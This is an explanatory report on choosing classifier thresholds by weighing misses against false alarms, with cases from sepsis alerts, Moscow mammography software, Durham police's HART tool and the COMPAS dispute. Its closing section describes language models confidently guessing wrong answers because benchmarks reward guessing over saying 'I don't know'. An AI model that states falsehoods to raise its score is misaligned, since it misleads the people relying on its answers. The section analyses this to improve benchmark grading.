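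Researchers may keep a default threshold even when they know what it implies. Dehghani and colleagues stated that a 50% threshold weights the two errors equally, and Chunta and colleagues explained why their decision needed a much higher threshold than Youden's index gave. Both teams still reported their main results at the default.

A vendor could make a hospital's freedom to choose its threshold more useful by leaving the threshold blank until the hospital has tested the model on past patients. The software could then show how many alerts and misses to expect at each score, as the PREDICT programme does for its clinical teams. This would take more work than accepting a suggested score, and a small hospital might have too few sepsis cases for a reliable test. Such a hospital could start with results from similar hospitals, if the vendor published them along with the range of relative weights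 on misses and false alarms that each score suits.

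## Building the chosen ratio into the model

Once a hospital or agency has chosen a ratio for weighing false alarms against missed cases, engineers can apply it after training by setting the threshold on the model's probabilities, or during training by giving some cases more weight.

### Two ways to apply a 3:1 ratio

Suppose a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. To apply this ratio after training, engineers would:

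1. train the model on the data as they are, counting every case once;
2. check on new cases that the probabilities are calibrated, and correct them if they aren't;
3. flag everyone whose probability is at least 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%.

To apply it during training, they would:

1. count every positive case three times, by tripling its contribution to the loss or by putting three copies of it in the data;
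2. train the model on the weighted data;
3. flag everyone whose score is at least 50%.

If the model can learn the true risks, both methods flag the same people. Among people with a 25% risk, there is one positive for every three negatives. Tripling the positives makes the numbers equal, so the model gives these people a score of 50%. In general, a true risk of p becomes a score of q = 3p / (3p + 1 − p).

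| True risk | Score after tripling the positives |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% |

These scores overstate everyone's risk. Tripling the positives triples the odds, so engineers can recover the probability by dividing the odds by three. This converts a score q into the probability p = q / (q + 3(1 − q)). A score of 25% becomes 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.25), or 10%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* uses the same kind of correction when a disease is more or less common in a hospital than in the training data.

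A team that forgets the correction can apply the ratio twice. If it triples the positives and also uses a 25% threshold, it will flag people whose true risk is as low as 10%, which implies a ratio of 9:1.

Weights can also vary from case to case. *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (Babii, Chen and colleagues, 2021) derives the weights from the harm of each of the four possible results, which may depend on a person's characteristics. Each positive gets a weight proportional to the extra harm of missing it, and each negative gets a weight proportional to the extra harm of flagging it. The paper proves that common methods, including logistic regression and deep learning, can approach the best possible decisions when trained with these weights.

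A planner might give more weight to everything that happens to a disadvantaged group. This multiplies the harm of false alarms and missed cases by the same amount, so the group's threshold stays the same, and a model that knew everyone's true risk would make the same decisions as before. To change those decisions, the planner would have to change how much a missed case counts relative to a false alarm within the group.

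### Which method to use

Applying the ratio after training is usually better. A hospital can change the threshold without retraining the model, and an outsider can see what the threshold is. Dominitz and Manski show that when a model is correct, one team can estimate the risks without knowing how bad each kind of error is, and another can choose the threshold later, with no loss. They note that Elkan also recommended training on the data as given and making the decisions afterwards.

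Weighting also seems to help less than expected. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, gave each case its own cost. For example, misclassifying an online comment cost more if human raters had agreed on whether it was toxic. Weighting or resampling the training cases by these costs brought mixed benefits or none. This is indirect evidence, because the costs differed between clear and ambiguous cases, not between misses and false alarms. Kang and Mussmann also cite a 2019 study by Byrd and Lipton, which found that weights affect large neural networks less as training continues, if the network can separate the classes perfectly. Once a network classifies every training case correctly, it has no misses or false alarms left to trade off.

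The best reason to weight the two kinds of error during training is that the model may be too simple to represent the true risks. Suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of patients with no symptoms, one symptom and two symptoms, whose true risks are 8%, 8% and 50%. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should flag only patients with two symptoms. But its model fits risk as a straight line against the number of symptoms, so it can't match all three risks.

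| | No symptoms | One symptom | Two symptoms | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 8% | 8% | 50% | 20% |
| Line fitted to unweighted data | 1% | 22% | 43% | 20% |
| Line fitted with positives counted four times | 16% | 46% | 75% | 50% |

The unweighted line wrongly flags patients with one symptom. Flagging 100 of them adds 92 false alarms and prevents 8 misses. Each miss counts as four false alarms, so preventing 8 misses justifies only 32 false alarms. The weighted line classifies all three groups correctly.

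Weighting doesn't always work, though. If the true risks were 10%, 10% and 70%, the weighted line would give patients with one symptom a score of 53% and still flag them. In both examples, the clinic could instead keep the unweighted line and raise the threshold to 40%.

### When the textbook threshold is not the best one

Dominitz and Manski studied this problem more generally, using four equally large groups of patients and 194,481 possible patterns of risk across them. For each model and threshold, they calculated the most welfare the population could lose compared with decisions made by a doctor who knew each group's true risk. Welfare ran from 0 for an untreated sick patient to 1 for an untreated healthy one.

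When the two errors were equally bad, the textbook threshold was 50%. With a logistic model, the loss per person could reach 0.31 at that threshold but only 0.26 at 60%. With a linear model, it could reach 0.34 at 50% but only 0.30 at 30% or 70%. A correct model produced no loss at 50%, but the loss could be 0.40 if a doctor used a threshold of 90%.

They also tested a classifier trained to make as few errors as possible, which builds in a 1:1 ratio. When the two errors were equally bad, its worst loss was 0.13, half that of the logistic model at its best threshold. When needless treatment was four times as bad as a missed case, its worst loss was 0.30, twice that of the logistic model. Training for a particular decision can therefore help a simple model a great deal, but only if the ratio used in training matches how bad the errors actually are.

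These figures describe worst cases, including patterns in which risk jumps up and down from group to group. When risk never fell from one group to the next and the two kinds of error were equally bad, the linear and logistic models did as well at 50% as at any other single threshold. Moving the threshold also brought no gain in simulated samples of 40 patients. The textbook threshold is therefore a sensible starting point, but a hospital with a simple model should also compare the total harm from errors at nearby thresholds, using patients the model hasn't seen.

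### The ratios hidden in ordinary training

Engineers who don't weight their data still use a loss that gives some cost ratios more influence than others. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) explains that the standard losses for training probability models are weighted averages of the cost of errors over all possible ratios. Earlier researchers had found versions of this result, the most general of which the statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989.

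Squared error is the easiest to work through. Let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c, so that the right threshold is c. Suppose a model gives a sick patient a probability of 30%. Every threshold above 30% misses this patient, at a cost of 1 − c. Averaging that cost evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives:

(1 − 0.3)² / 2 = 0.245

This is half the squared error, which is (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49. If the patient is healthy, every threshold below 30% raises a false alarm, and the average cost is 0.3² / 2, again half the squared error. Training a model to reduce squared error therefore reduces the average cost of its decisions across all thresholds, weighted equally.

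Log loss, the usual choice for logistic regression and neural networks, instead gives each threshold c a weight of 1 / (c(1 − c)), which is about 101 at 1% and 4 at 50%. Log loss gives slightly more total weight to thresholds between 1% and 10% than to those between 10% and 50%, whereas squared error gives the higher range more than four times as much weight as the lower range.

With plenty of data and a flexible model, this difference hardly matters, because the true probability minimises both losses. A model too simple to fit the true probabilities will be wrong somewhere, and the choice of loss affects where. Buja and colleagues therefore suggest "tailoring" the loss by concentrating its weight around the threshold people will use. They expect this to help linear models much more than flexible ones. In the clinic example, any line that crosses 20% between one symptom and two would minimise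 a loss with all its weight at 20%. But the probabilities from such a line could be badly wrong elsewhere, so the clinic would have to retrain the model if its cost ratio changed.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Whichever method engineers use, they need to test whether the model's decisions are any good at the chosen ratio. Net benefit does this by counting the true positives and subtracting the false positives, weighted by the odds of the threshold:

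**net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)**

Here n is the number of people assessed. The odds, t / (1 − t), are 1 divided by the cost ratio, so at a 20% threshold, four false positives cancel one true positive.

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, a 20% threshold gives 30 true positives and 70 false positives. The net benefit is 0.030 − 0.070 / 4 = 0.0125, equivalent to finding 12.5 cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms. A 5% threshold gives 54 true positives and 346 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.054 − 0.346 / 19 = 0.0358.

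The second figure is higher, but that doesn't make 5% the better threshold, because the two calculations give false alarms different weights. A fair comparison holds the cost ratio fixed:

| Net benefit per 1,000 people | Cost ratio of 4:1 | Cost ratio of 19:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag at 20% | 12.5 | 26.3 |
| Flag at 5% | −32.5 | 35.8 |
| Flag everyone | −175 | 10.5 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 |

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, weighing false alarms against missed cases by the ratio each threshold implies. The plot usually includes a flat line at zero for flagging nobody and a falling line for flagging everyone, which reaches zero when the threshold equals the base rate. A model is useful at a given threshold only if its curve is above both lines.

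For the 1,000 people, the model's curve is above both lines at thresholds from 1% to 30%. Below 1%, the model flags everyone, and above 30% it flags nobody, so a hospital could do just as well without it in those two ranges.

Poor calibration lowers the curve. Millard and colleagues suggest adding another line to show the model's net benefit after perfect recalibration. In their simulated data, recalibration would have greatly increased net benefit at thresholds between 10% and 60%. A hospital that saw such a gap between the two lines could recalibrate its model before paying for a new one.

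### Cost curves

A cost curve plots the harm from errors, so lower is better. Millard and colleagues show that one type, the Brier curve, contains the same information as a decision curve. It makes the costs of a miss and a false alarm add up to 2 at every threshold, so at 20% a miss costs 1.6 and a false alarm 0.4. In the 1,000-person example, the loss at that threshold is 1.6 × 0.030 + 0.4 × 0.070 = 0.076. If b is the base rate, the two measures are related by:

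net benefit = b − loss / (2(1 − t))

This gives 0.06 − 0.076 / 1.6 = 0.0125, as before. At any one threshold, the two curves always favour the same model.

Decision curves and Brier curves can disagree when averaged over several thresholds, because a decision curve keeps the cost of a miss fixed, while a Brier curve keeps the total cost of a miss and a false alarm fixed. Millard and colleagues give the example of a clinic that offers lifestyle advice to some patients and advice plus statins to those at higher risk. A false alarm costs the burden of the treatment, and a miss costs its benefit minus that burden, so the two costs add up to the benefit. Keeping the total fixed therefore assumes that adding statins brings no extra benefit, while keeping the cost of a miss fixed assumes that any extra benefit equals the extra burden. A clinic that wants a single average should instead estimate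 the costs of each treatment.

### When people agree only on a range

Officials may agree that a miss is between 4 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm without agreeing on an exact ratio. They don't need one if the same model has the higher net benefit at every corresponding threshold, from 5% to 20%. Otherwise, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the harm from errors over only the agreed range. This responds to a common criticism that the Brier score (the average squared error) includes ratios no doctor would consider.

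Restricting the range can change which model looks better. The table compares the model in the 1,000-person example with one that gives 20 of the same people a 90% risk and the other 980 about 4.3%. The costs of a miss and a false alarm in the table add up to 1.

| Average cost of errors per 1,000 people | All thresholds | Thresholds from 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.5 | 34.1 |
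| Rival model | 21.0 | 37.0 |

The rival model misses 42 of the 60 true cases, so it performs worse over the range of thresholds that matters here. It scores better over the full range because it is very good at finding a few people at extreme risk.

Someone still has to decide how to spread the weight within the range. Spacing thresholds evenly from 5% to 20% puts half the weight on ratios below 7:1. Spacing the ratios evenly on a logarithmic scale would move the midpoint to about 8.7:1 and give misses more influence.

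*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* instead deals with uncertainty about the base rate. It keeps the cost ratio fixed and averages net benefit over a stated range of base rates, which suits a model that many different hospitals will use. The researchers say that also allowing for uncertain costs leads to formulas that are hard to interpret and slow to compute.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

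A system can also abstain, leaving some cases to a human reviewer. This adds the cost of the review and the harm from the reviewer's mistakes.

Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1, a miss 4 and a review 0.4. For a person with risk p, the expected loss is 1 − p if the model flags them and 4p if it doesn't. If the reviewer is always right, review has the lowest expected loss when p is between 10% and 60%. The single threshold of 20% therefore becomes two thresholds, much like Pauker and Kassirer's range for ordering a diagnostic test. If the reviewer is wrong in 10% of cases, the range shrinks to between about 14% and 38%. If a review carried a loss of 0.8 or more, even a perfect reviewer would never reduce the expected loss.

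In the 1,000-person example, the system would send the 100 people at 30% risk to a perfect reviewer. Reviewing them costs 40, instead of the 70 their false alarms would have cost, so the total cost falls from 190 to 160. If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the total falls only to 179.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested another way of choosing which cases to refer. Their method, conformal prediction, lists every plausible label for a case, and the system refers the case unless the list contains exactly one label. The standard version aims to include the true label in a set share of all cases, such as 90%. When positives are rare, it can meet that target while omitting the true label for almost all positives. In tests on 15 datasets, setting a separate target for each class raised the share of rare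 cases whose list included the true label by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

The researchers also calculate a break-even price per review by dividing the total saving from avoided errors by the number of cases referred. In the 1,000-person example, a perfect reviewer avoids 70 false alarms in 100 referrals, so a review is worth at most 0.7 times the cost of a false alarm. But their method selects cases for referral based on the accuracy target, not the costs. An agency could therefore save money on average and still refer many cases where the review costs more than it saves.

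### Resetting mammography software in Moscow

In *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) tried to choose better thresholds for software that reads mammograms. They used past examinations of 663,606 women over 40 in Moscow, scored by a total of seven versions of three commercial products. Radiologists had rated 2.9% of the mammograms as suspicious, and the researchers treated the radiologists' ratings as correct.

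For each version, they compared the threshold that maximized Youden's index with one from their own method. On average, the new thresholds raised sensitivity from 64% to 87% and lowered specificity from 80% to 49%. The detailed results show that false positives rose sharply, although the abstract reports that they fell.

The researchers call their method net benefit, but their formulas differ from the standard ones. One of their two curves subtracts true negatives, as if correctly clearing a healthy woman did harm, and the other adds false positives, as if they did good. They set the threshold where the curves cross. Specificity was between 48% and 51% for all seven versions, so each flagged about half the women. The researchers don't state a cost ratio.

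The standard formula gives the ratios that would justify the change. Per 1,000 women, the new thresholds find about 7 more suspicious cases but add about 300 false positives, or roughly 45 for each extra case.

| Net benefit per 1,000 women | Youden thresholds | New thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 25:1 | 11.0 | 5.7 |
| 50:1 | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| 100:1 | 16.8 | 20.5 |

The researchers defend the change partly on financial grounds. They put the cost of a false positive at no more than 4,886 roubles, and the cost of treating breast cancer at about 305,000 roubles at stage 1, 426,000 at stage 2 and 545,000 at stage 4. A miss that delays treatment from stage 1 to stage 2 adds about 25 times the cost of a false positive, which is too little to justify the new thresholds. A delay until stage 4 adds about 49 times the cost, which is barely enough.

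These sums leave out deaths, and including them would raise the ratio considerably. The researchers propose that a radiologist read every mammogram as well, so many false positives might take only a few minutes of extra attention. Both points favour lower thresholds than Youden's index gives. But the radiologist might also catch many cases the software misses, which would make those misses less harmful. The study can't measure this, because it counts a case as real only if a radiologist found it.

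## Checking which ratio the system applies, and to whom

Once engineers have built a cost ratio into a model, the organisation that uses it still has to check that its decisions follow that ratio. New cases may differ from the training data, and staff may disregard the scores. A basic audit has four steps:

1. save every score, along with the system's advice and the final decision;
2. follow each person for long enough to learn the outcome;
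3. work out how often the outcome occurred among people just above and just below the threshold;
4. convert that frequency into a cost ratio, for everyone together and for each group separately.

If 14% of the people just above the threshold and 12% of those just below it go on to offend, the threshold corresponds to a risk of about 13%. At that threshold, the system treats a missed case as about 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio of total false alarms to total misses can't be used instead, because it also depends on how accurate the model is.

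### Durham's tool on new cases

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with Geoffrey Barnes, who had worked on Philadelphia's probation models. The tool was meant to advise custody officers, who decide after an arrest whether to prosecute a suspect. It used 34 facts, mostly about the suspect's criminal record, to forecast the suspect's offending over the next two years. "High risk" meant a new serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence. "Moderate risk" meant only lesser offences, and "low risk" meant none. A moderate rating made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*).

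Barnes built the tool on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested it on all 14,882 events from 2013. The police didn't have the tool then, so its forecasts couldn't have affected what these suspects did next.

| | Estimate from 2008–2012 data | Test on 2013 data |
|---|---|---|
| Events rated high risk | 16.7% | 18.5% |
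| Events followed by a serious offence | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Sensitivity for serious offences | 72.6% | 52.75% |
| Positive predictive value of a high-risk rating | 48.5% | 33.8% |
| High-risk false positives per false negative | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Forecasts that were too high per forecast that was too low | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Non-offenders rated high risk per serious offender rated low risk | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The tool caught far fewer of the future serious offenders than its builders had estimated. Some drop is normal on new data, and Philadelphia's third model had an even larger one. Urwin suggests that rising violent and sexual crime made 2013 unusual, but the share of events followed by a serious offence rose only slightly. The original estimate may have been too optimistic, as in Philadelphia, if the same suspects appeared in both the cases used to build the model and those held back to test it.

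Urwin's conclusion that the tool became more cautious is true if we count every forecast that was too high or too low, or only the most extreme errors. But for serious offences, the tool made fewer false alarms per miss than before, as false alarms rose from 8.6% to 12.2% of all events and misses from 3.1% to 5.6%. The tool was less accurate on the new cases, which is enough to change all three ratios. It could not have adjusted to the rise in crime, because nobody had retrained it and the new offences happened after the dates of its forecasts.

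The ratio of 3.1 compares 332 non-offenders rated high risk with 108 serious offenders rated low risk. It omits 726 events in which the tool rated a future serious offender as moderate risk. Urwin considers these errors less dangerous, but only a moderate rating could spare a suspect prosecution. The thesis's claim that the force can be 98% sure of avoiding the worst error applies only to low-risk ratings, 2.4% of which preceded a serious offence. Among moderate ratings, 9.6% did.

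The thesis calls all these ratios "cost ratios", although they compare error counts, and doesn't state how much worse the force considered a miss than a false alarm. The method used earlier for Philadelphia gives a rough answer. The average risk was 9.6% among suspects rated moderate and 33.8% among those rated high, which implies that a miss counted as between 2.0 and 9.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

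An auditor could narrow that range by studying close calls. The tool's 509 decision trees vote on the outcome, and one suspect received 198 votes for low risk, 196 for moderate and 115 for high. The police later arrested this suspect for arson with intent to endanger life and for grievous bodily harm, so the low rating counted as a very dangerous error. But a court found the suspect not guilty. In the other two misses that Urwin examined, the police took no further action after the arrest. An audit based on convictions wouldn't have counted any of the three as a missed serious offender.

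### What became of the tool

Durham police assessed 12,200 people 22,265 times between 2016 and 2021, according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*. About 15% of the ratings were high risk, which made a suspect ineligible for Checkpoint. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, says the force stopped using the model earlier, in September 2020. The force said it stopped because of the resources needed to keep refreshing the model and meet ethical and legal requirements.

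Thompson also reports a later test, on people whom the police brought into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. The tool's forecasts were right 53.8% of the time and custody officers' forecasts 52.2%. Random guessing among the three possible outcomes would be right only a third of the time, although Fair Trials, which campaigns against such tools, called the result no better than flipping a coin. Rating everyone moderate is a harder baseline to beat, and would have been right 48% of the time in 2013. Accuracy is a poor measure of this tool, because Barnes designed it to avoid some errors more than others.

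The force hasn't released figures on how many people it charged or diverted after each rating, so outsiders can study the ratio behind the tool's forecasts but not the ratio behind the decisions officers made with them.

### When people disagree with the score

During a trial in autumn 2016, custody officers recorded their own forecasts without seeing the tool's. Urwin found that they agreed with the tool in 56% of 888 cases, and Oswald and colleagues later put the figure at 55.5%. This is only modest agreement, since the officers and the tool would have agreed about 45% of the time if they had each assigned their ratings at random in the same proportions.

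The officers rated 6.4% of suspects high risk, while the tool rated 15.1% high risk. If about 12% of these suspects went on to commit a serious offence, as in 2013, the officers must have missed at least 46% of them. (Thompson reports that officers caught 81.2% in the later test, which is hard to reconcile with such sparing use of the rating and may refer to a different measure.)

The officers had to say whether they thought the suspect would be arrested for a serious offence. Someone who says yes only when this is more likely than not is using a 50% threshold, and so treating the two errors as equally bad. The tool's threshold was much lower, so an officer and the tool could both estimate a suspect's risk at 35% and still give different ratings. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that the officers were less worried about serious crime.

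Staff who can see a score and overrule it may apply a different threshold from the one the system advises. Suppose a hospital's alert fires at a 5% risk, but nurses act only when the risk is above 15%. The alert's threshold implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, while the nurses' threshold implies that it is only 5.7 times as bad. If the nurses instead ignore half the alerts at random, the ward misses more patients, but a different ratio would not explain which ones.

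Courts can depart from a threshold in both directions. Suppose a tool advises detention at a 20% risk, which implies a 4:1 cost ratio, and judges see 1,000 defendants:

| Risk | Defendants | Detained if judges follow the tool | Detained in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 25% | 200 | 200 | 60 |
| 8% | 700 | 0 | 70 |

The judges release most of the defendants at 25% risk, as if a miss were less than 3 times as bad as a false alarm. But they also jail 70 people at 8% risk, as if a miss were at least 11.5 times as bad. If the scores contain everything the judges know about risk, the court could jail 70 more of the people at 25% instead of those 70, and prevent about 12 offences without jailing more people in total.

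But judges may have information that the tool lacks. An auditor can test this by following the 140 people whom judges released despite a predicted risk of 25%. If only 10% of them offend, the judges were good at spotting the safer ones. If 25% do, the judges' reasons for release added nothing to the prediction. No equally simple test exists for the 70 low-risk people in jail, because nobody sees what they would have done if released.

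Overrides can be frequent in practice, as in Allegheny County, where hotline staff often ignored the tool's "mandatory" label. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) also cites some evidence that overrides make predictions worse. In a 2018 study by Guay and Parent, they appeared to make the tool less accurate overall, although clinicians who raised a risk rating predicted better than those who lowered one.

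One likely problem is double counting, since a judge who raises a defendant's score because of a long criminal record may be counting that record twice. Kent and colleagues recommend that staff override a tool only for facts it doesn't include, such as a gang's threats against the person, and that they write down the reason. Durham's officers sometimes had such facts. In five of Urwin's nine case studies, the national police database contained warnings, such as ones about violence or mental health, that the tool couldn't use. Kent and colleagues also want oversight committees to track how often staff override a tool and in which direction.

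Using a tool makes it harder to audit. If the police watch a high-risk person closely and the person doesn't offend, the records show a false alarm, although the supervision may have prevented an offence. Kent and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials could separate mistaken predictions from successful supervision, but these would be expensive. Without such evidence, a force that retrained its model on the new data might wrongly lower its risk estimates for the people whom supervision had kept from offending.

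### The dispute over COMPAS

Auditing everyone together can hide differences between groups. Racial differences were hard to check for in Durham's data because 97% of the people arrested there were white. The best-known dispute about such differences is over COMPAS, which rates people's risk as low (scores of 1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10).

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. It counted medium and high scores together as predictions of rearrest. The law professor Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, summarises the results:

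| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those not rearrested | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Northpointe, which owned the tool, replied that a flag meant the same thing for Black and white defendants, since about 60% of those flagged in each group were rearrested. Mayson explains that both sides had their facts right but used different measures of equality.

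The conflict follows from the arithmetic. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for every true positive. The number of true positives is the sensitivity times the number of true cases. Dividing the false positives by the number of non-cases, and writing b for the base rate, gives:

**false-positive rate = sensitivity × b / (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) / PPV**

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 60% for two groups. If 50% of one group and 40% of the other are rearrested, the tool's false-positive rates are 40% for the first group and 27% for the second. The false-positive rates can match only if the rearrest rates do, or in special cases such as perfect prediction. Kent and colleagues cite a proof by Jon Kleinberg and others that the same conflict arises for calibrated scores in general.

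The next example uses calibrated scores and one threshold. Each group has 1,000 people, each with a risk of either 60% or 20%. The court considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm, so it flags everyone with a risk of at least 33%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk | 500 | 250 |
| People at 20% risk | 500 | 750 |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
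| False-positive rate | 33% | 14% |
| Share of true cases missed | 25% | 50% |
| Error-count ratio | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Cost ratio | 2:1 | 2:1 |

The court applies the same rule to everyone, but it flags harmless people in Group A at more than twice the rate of harmless people in Group B. The gap can be larger in practice. Mayson describes a model of domestic violence arrests in which the base rate was 11% for Black defendants and 6% for white defendants. When its designers made forecasts of no rearrest equally reliable for both groups, the false-positive rate was 24% for Black defendants and 2% for white defendants.

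### One threshold for everyone

The best argument for a single threshold is that it weighs errors the same way for everyone, so two people with the same risk get the same decision, whatever their group. To raise Group B's false-positive rate to Group A's, the court would have to flag about 167 people in Group B whose risk is only 20%. That would add 133 false alarms and prevent 33 misses, or four false alarms for each miss avoided, when the court considers a miss only twice as bad as a false alarm. People in Group A with the same 20% risk would remain free.

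The court could instead lower Group A's rate by releasing about 286 of the group's members at 60% risk, which would add roughly 171 offences. Mayson reports that Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues examined a similar change using the Broward County data. They estimated that equalising false-positive rates without detaining more people would increase violent crime by 7%. Because most violent crime in America is between people of the same race, many of the additional victims could be Black.

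In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman defends the importance of error rates. She argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what officials should believe about people, while errors concern how the state treats them. On this view, a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives suggests unfairness. It isn't proof, because the ratio can differ even when both groups have the same threshold and cost ratio, as in the example, where the error-count ratio is three times as high in Group A.

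Mayson's survey of fairness measures calls this one "equal cost ratios", which repeats the confusion that arose in Philadelphia. According to Mayson, stakeholders in the city's model for domestic violence arraignments considered a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the designers aimed for ten false positives per false negative. Requiring that ratio of errors in every group could force the designers to use different thresholds for people with the same risk.

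Still, the argument for one threshold works only if the same score means the same risk for everyone. Kent and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Melissa Hamilton that found COMPAS systematically overestimated women's risk. Suppose a score of 7 means a 40% risk for men and a 25% risk for women. A court that detains everyone scoring 7 or higher treats a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm for men, but 3 times as bad for women. To apply the same ratio to both, the court would need separate score thresholds or a model that took sex into account.

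Biased arrest data cause a similar problem that is harder to detect. If police arrest 80% of offenders in one group and 50% in another, a 20% risk of arrest means a 25% risk of offending in the first group and a 40% risk in the second. A system that flagged everyone above that risk of arrest would treat a missed offender as 3 times as bad as a false alarm in the more heavily policed group and 1.5 times as bad in the other. Mayson argues that designers can't reliably correct for this, because nobody knows the true rates of offending, and that they should stop predicting "any arrest".

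As a compromise, Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, use data on 300,000 arraignments to train a model only on white offenders, then apply it to everyone, so that it treats Black offenders as if they were white. This answers the complaint that risk models learn from harsher treatment of Black people. But Mayson reports that Berk and others have found that past misdemeanour convictions predict serious arrests less well for people of colour. A model trained on white offenders could therefore overstate the risk of Black offenders with long records.

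A single threshold also assumes that an error does equal harm in every group. If jailing many people from one neighbourhood does extra damage to the families and businesses left behind, a false alarm there is worse than one elsewhere, and by the ordinary formula the threshold should be higher. The law professor Aziz Huq similarly argues that prediction should not place a net burden on communities of colour. Applying that test would require estimating the wider harms and benefits, which error rates don't measure.

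Mayson would rather change what happens after someone is flagged. If a high score led to help with housing or treatment instead of jail, a false alarm would do less harm, and a difference in false-positive rates would matter less. This proposal is stronger for supervision and social services than for the few defendants who pose an immediate danger, because a court may still have to decide whether to jail them.

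### Thresholds that suit the patient

Different thresholds are often much easier to justify in medicine, because age can change both the harm and the benefit of treatment. Suppose a drug does 5 units of harm to a 45-year-old woman and brings a net benefit of 95 units if she would otherwise fall ill. Her threshold is 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%. For a 75-year-old, the drug does 15 units of harm and brings a net benefit of 45, so the threshold is 25%. If both have a 10% risk of falling ill, only the younger woman should take the drug. Tamoxifen is a real example, since it causes many more strokes and blood clots in older women.

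Age usually affects the prediction too. Many diseases are more common among older people, so a single threshold will tend to give healthy older patients more false alarms than healthy younger ones, for the same reason that harmless people in Group A got more. But older patients also benefit when the test finds a disease, whereas detaining a defendant mostly benefits other people. Unequal false-positive rates are therefore a more serious objection to a bail tool than to a screening test.

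Differences in values can justify different thresholds for patients of the same age and health, as with the two statin patients whose thresholds were about 9% and 1%. If both have a 5% risk, their doctor treats them fairly by prescribing the drug only to the patient with the 1% threshold.

Courts have less room to set a different threshold for each person. Jail does more harm to a defendant who would lose a job or leave children without a parent, so the formula would give that person a higher threshold for detention. But a court that followed it would jail unemployed and childless people while releasing others who posed the same risk, and employment may depend on race or class.

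Personal thresholds also make a hospital's records harder to interpret. If Black patients receive a statin less often than white patients at the same risk, as happens in America, the difference could come from the patients' preferences, from worse access to care or from doctors who never offered the drug. A hospital that records only risks and prescriptions can't separate these explanations. It would also need to record whether the doctor offered the drug, what the patient decided and why.

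## What carries over to the objectives of general-purpose AI

Like classifiers, chatbots can make mistakes in opposite directions, although nobody can look up a chatbot's threshold. A chatbot can guess when it should have said "I don't know", or give no answer when it could have given a correct one. Asked about chest pain, it can advise a healthy person to go to hospital or a sick person to stay at home. Four findings about classifiers may therefore apply to general-purpose AI: a system makes trade-offs even when nobody states them, people revise a stated objective once they see its results, one model may need different thresholds for different users, and values can enter a system that has no visible threshold.

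### Grading that rewards a guess

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) partly blame benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded this way. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model gets the highest average score by always guessing.

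This kind of grading implies a threshold of 0%, although no benchmark states one. A revised version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives the results of two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

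o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but it gives about 12 extra wrong answers for each extra right one, so it is the better model only if a wrong answer is less than a twelfth as bad as withholding a right one.

The researchers' remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. Suppose a wrong answer loses L points. A guess then earns p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is more than the zero points for abstaining only if p is above L / (1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a threshold t, the benchmark sets L / (1 + L) equal to t, which gives:

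**L = t / (1 − t)**

A wrong answer loses 1 point at a 50% confidence threshold, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. Doctors and courts use the same rule. Giving an answer corresponds to flagging a case, so a wrong answer is a false positive and a withheld right answer is a false negative. A 75% threshold therefore treats a false positive as three times as bad as a false negative.

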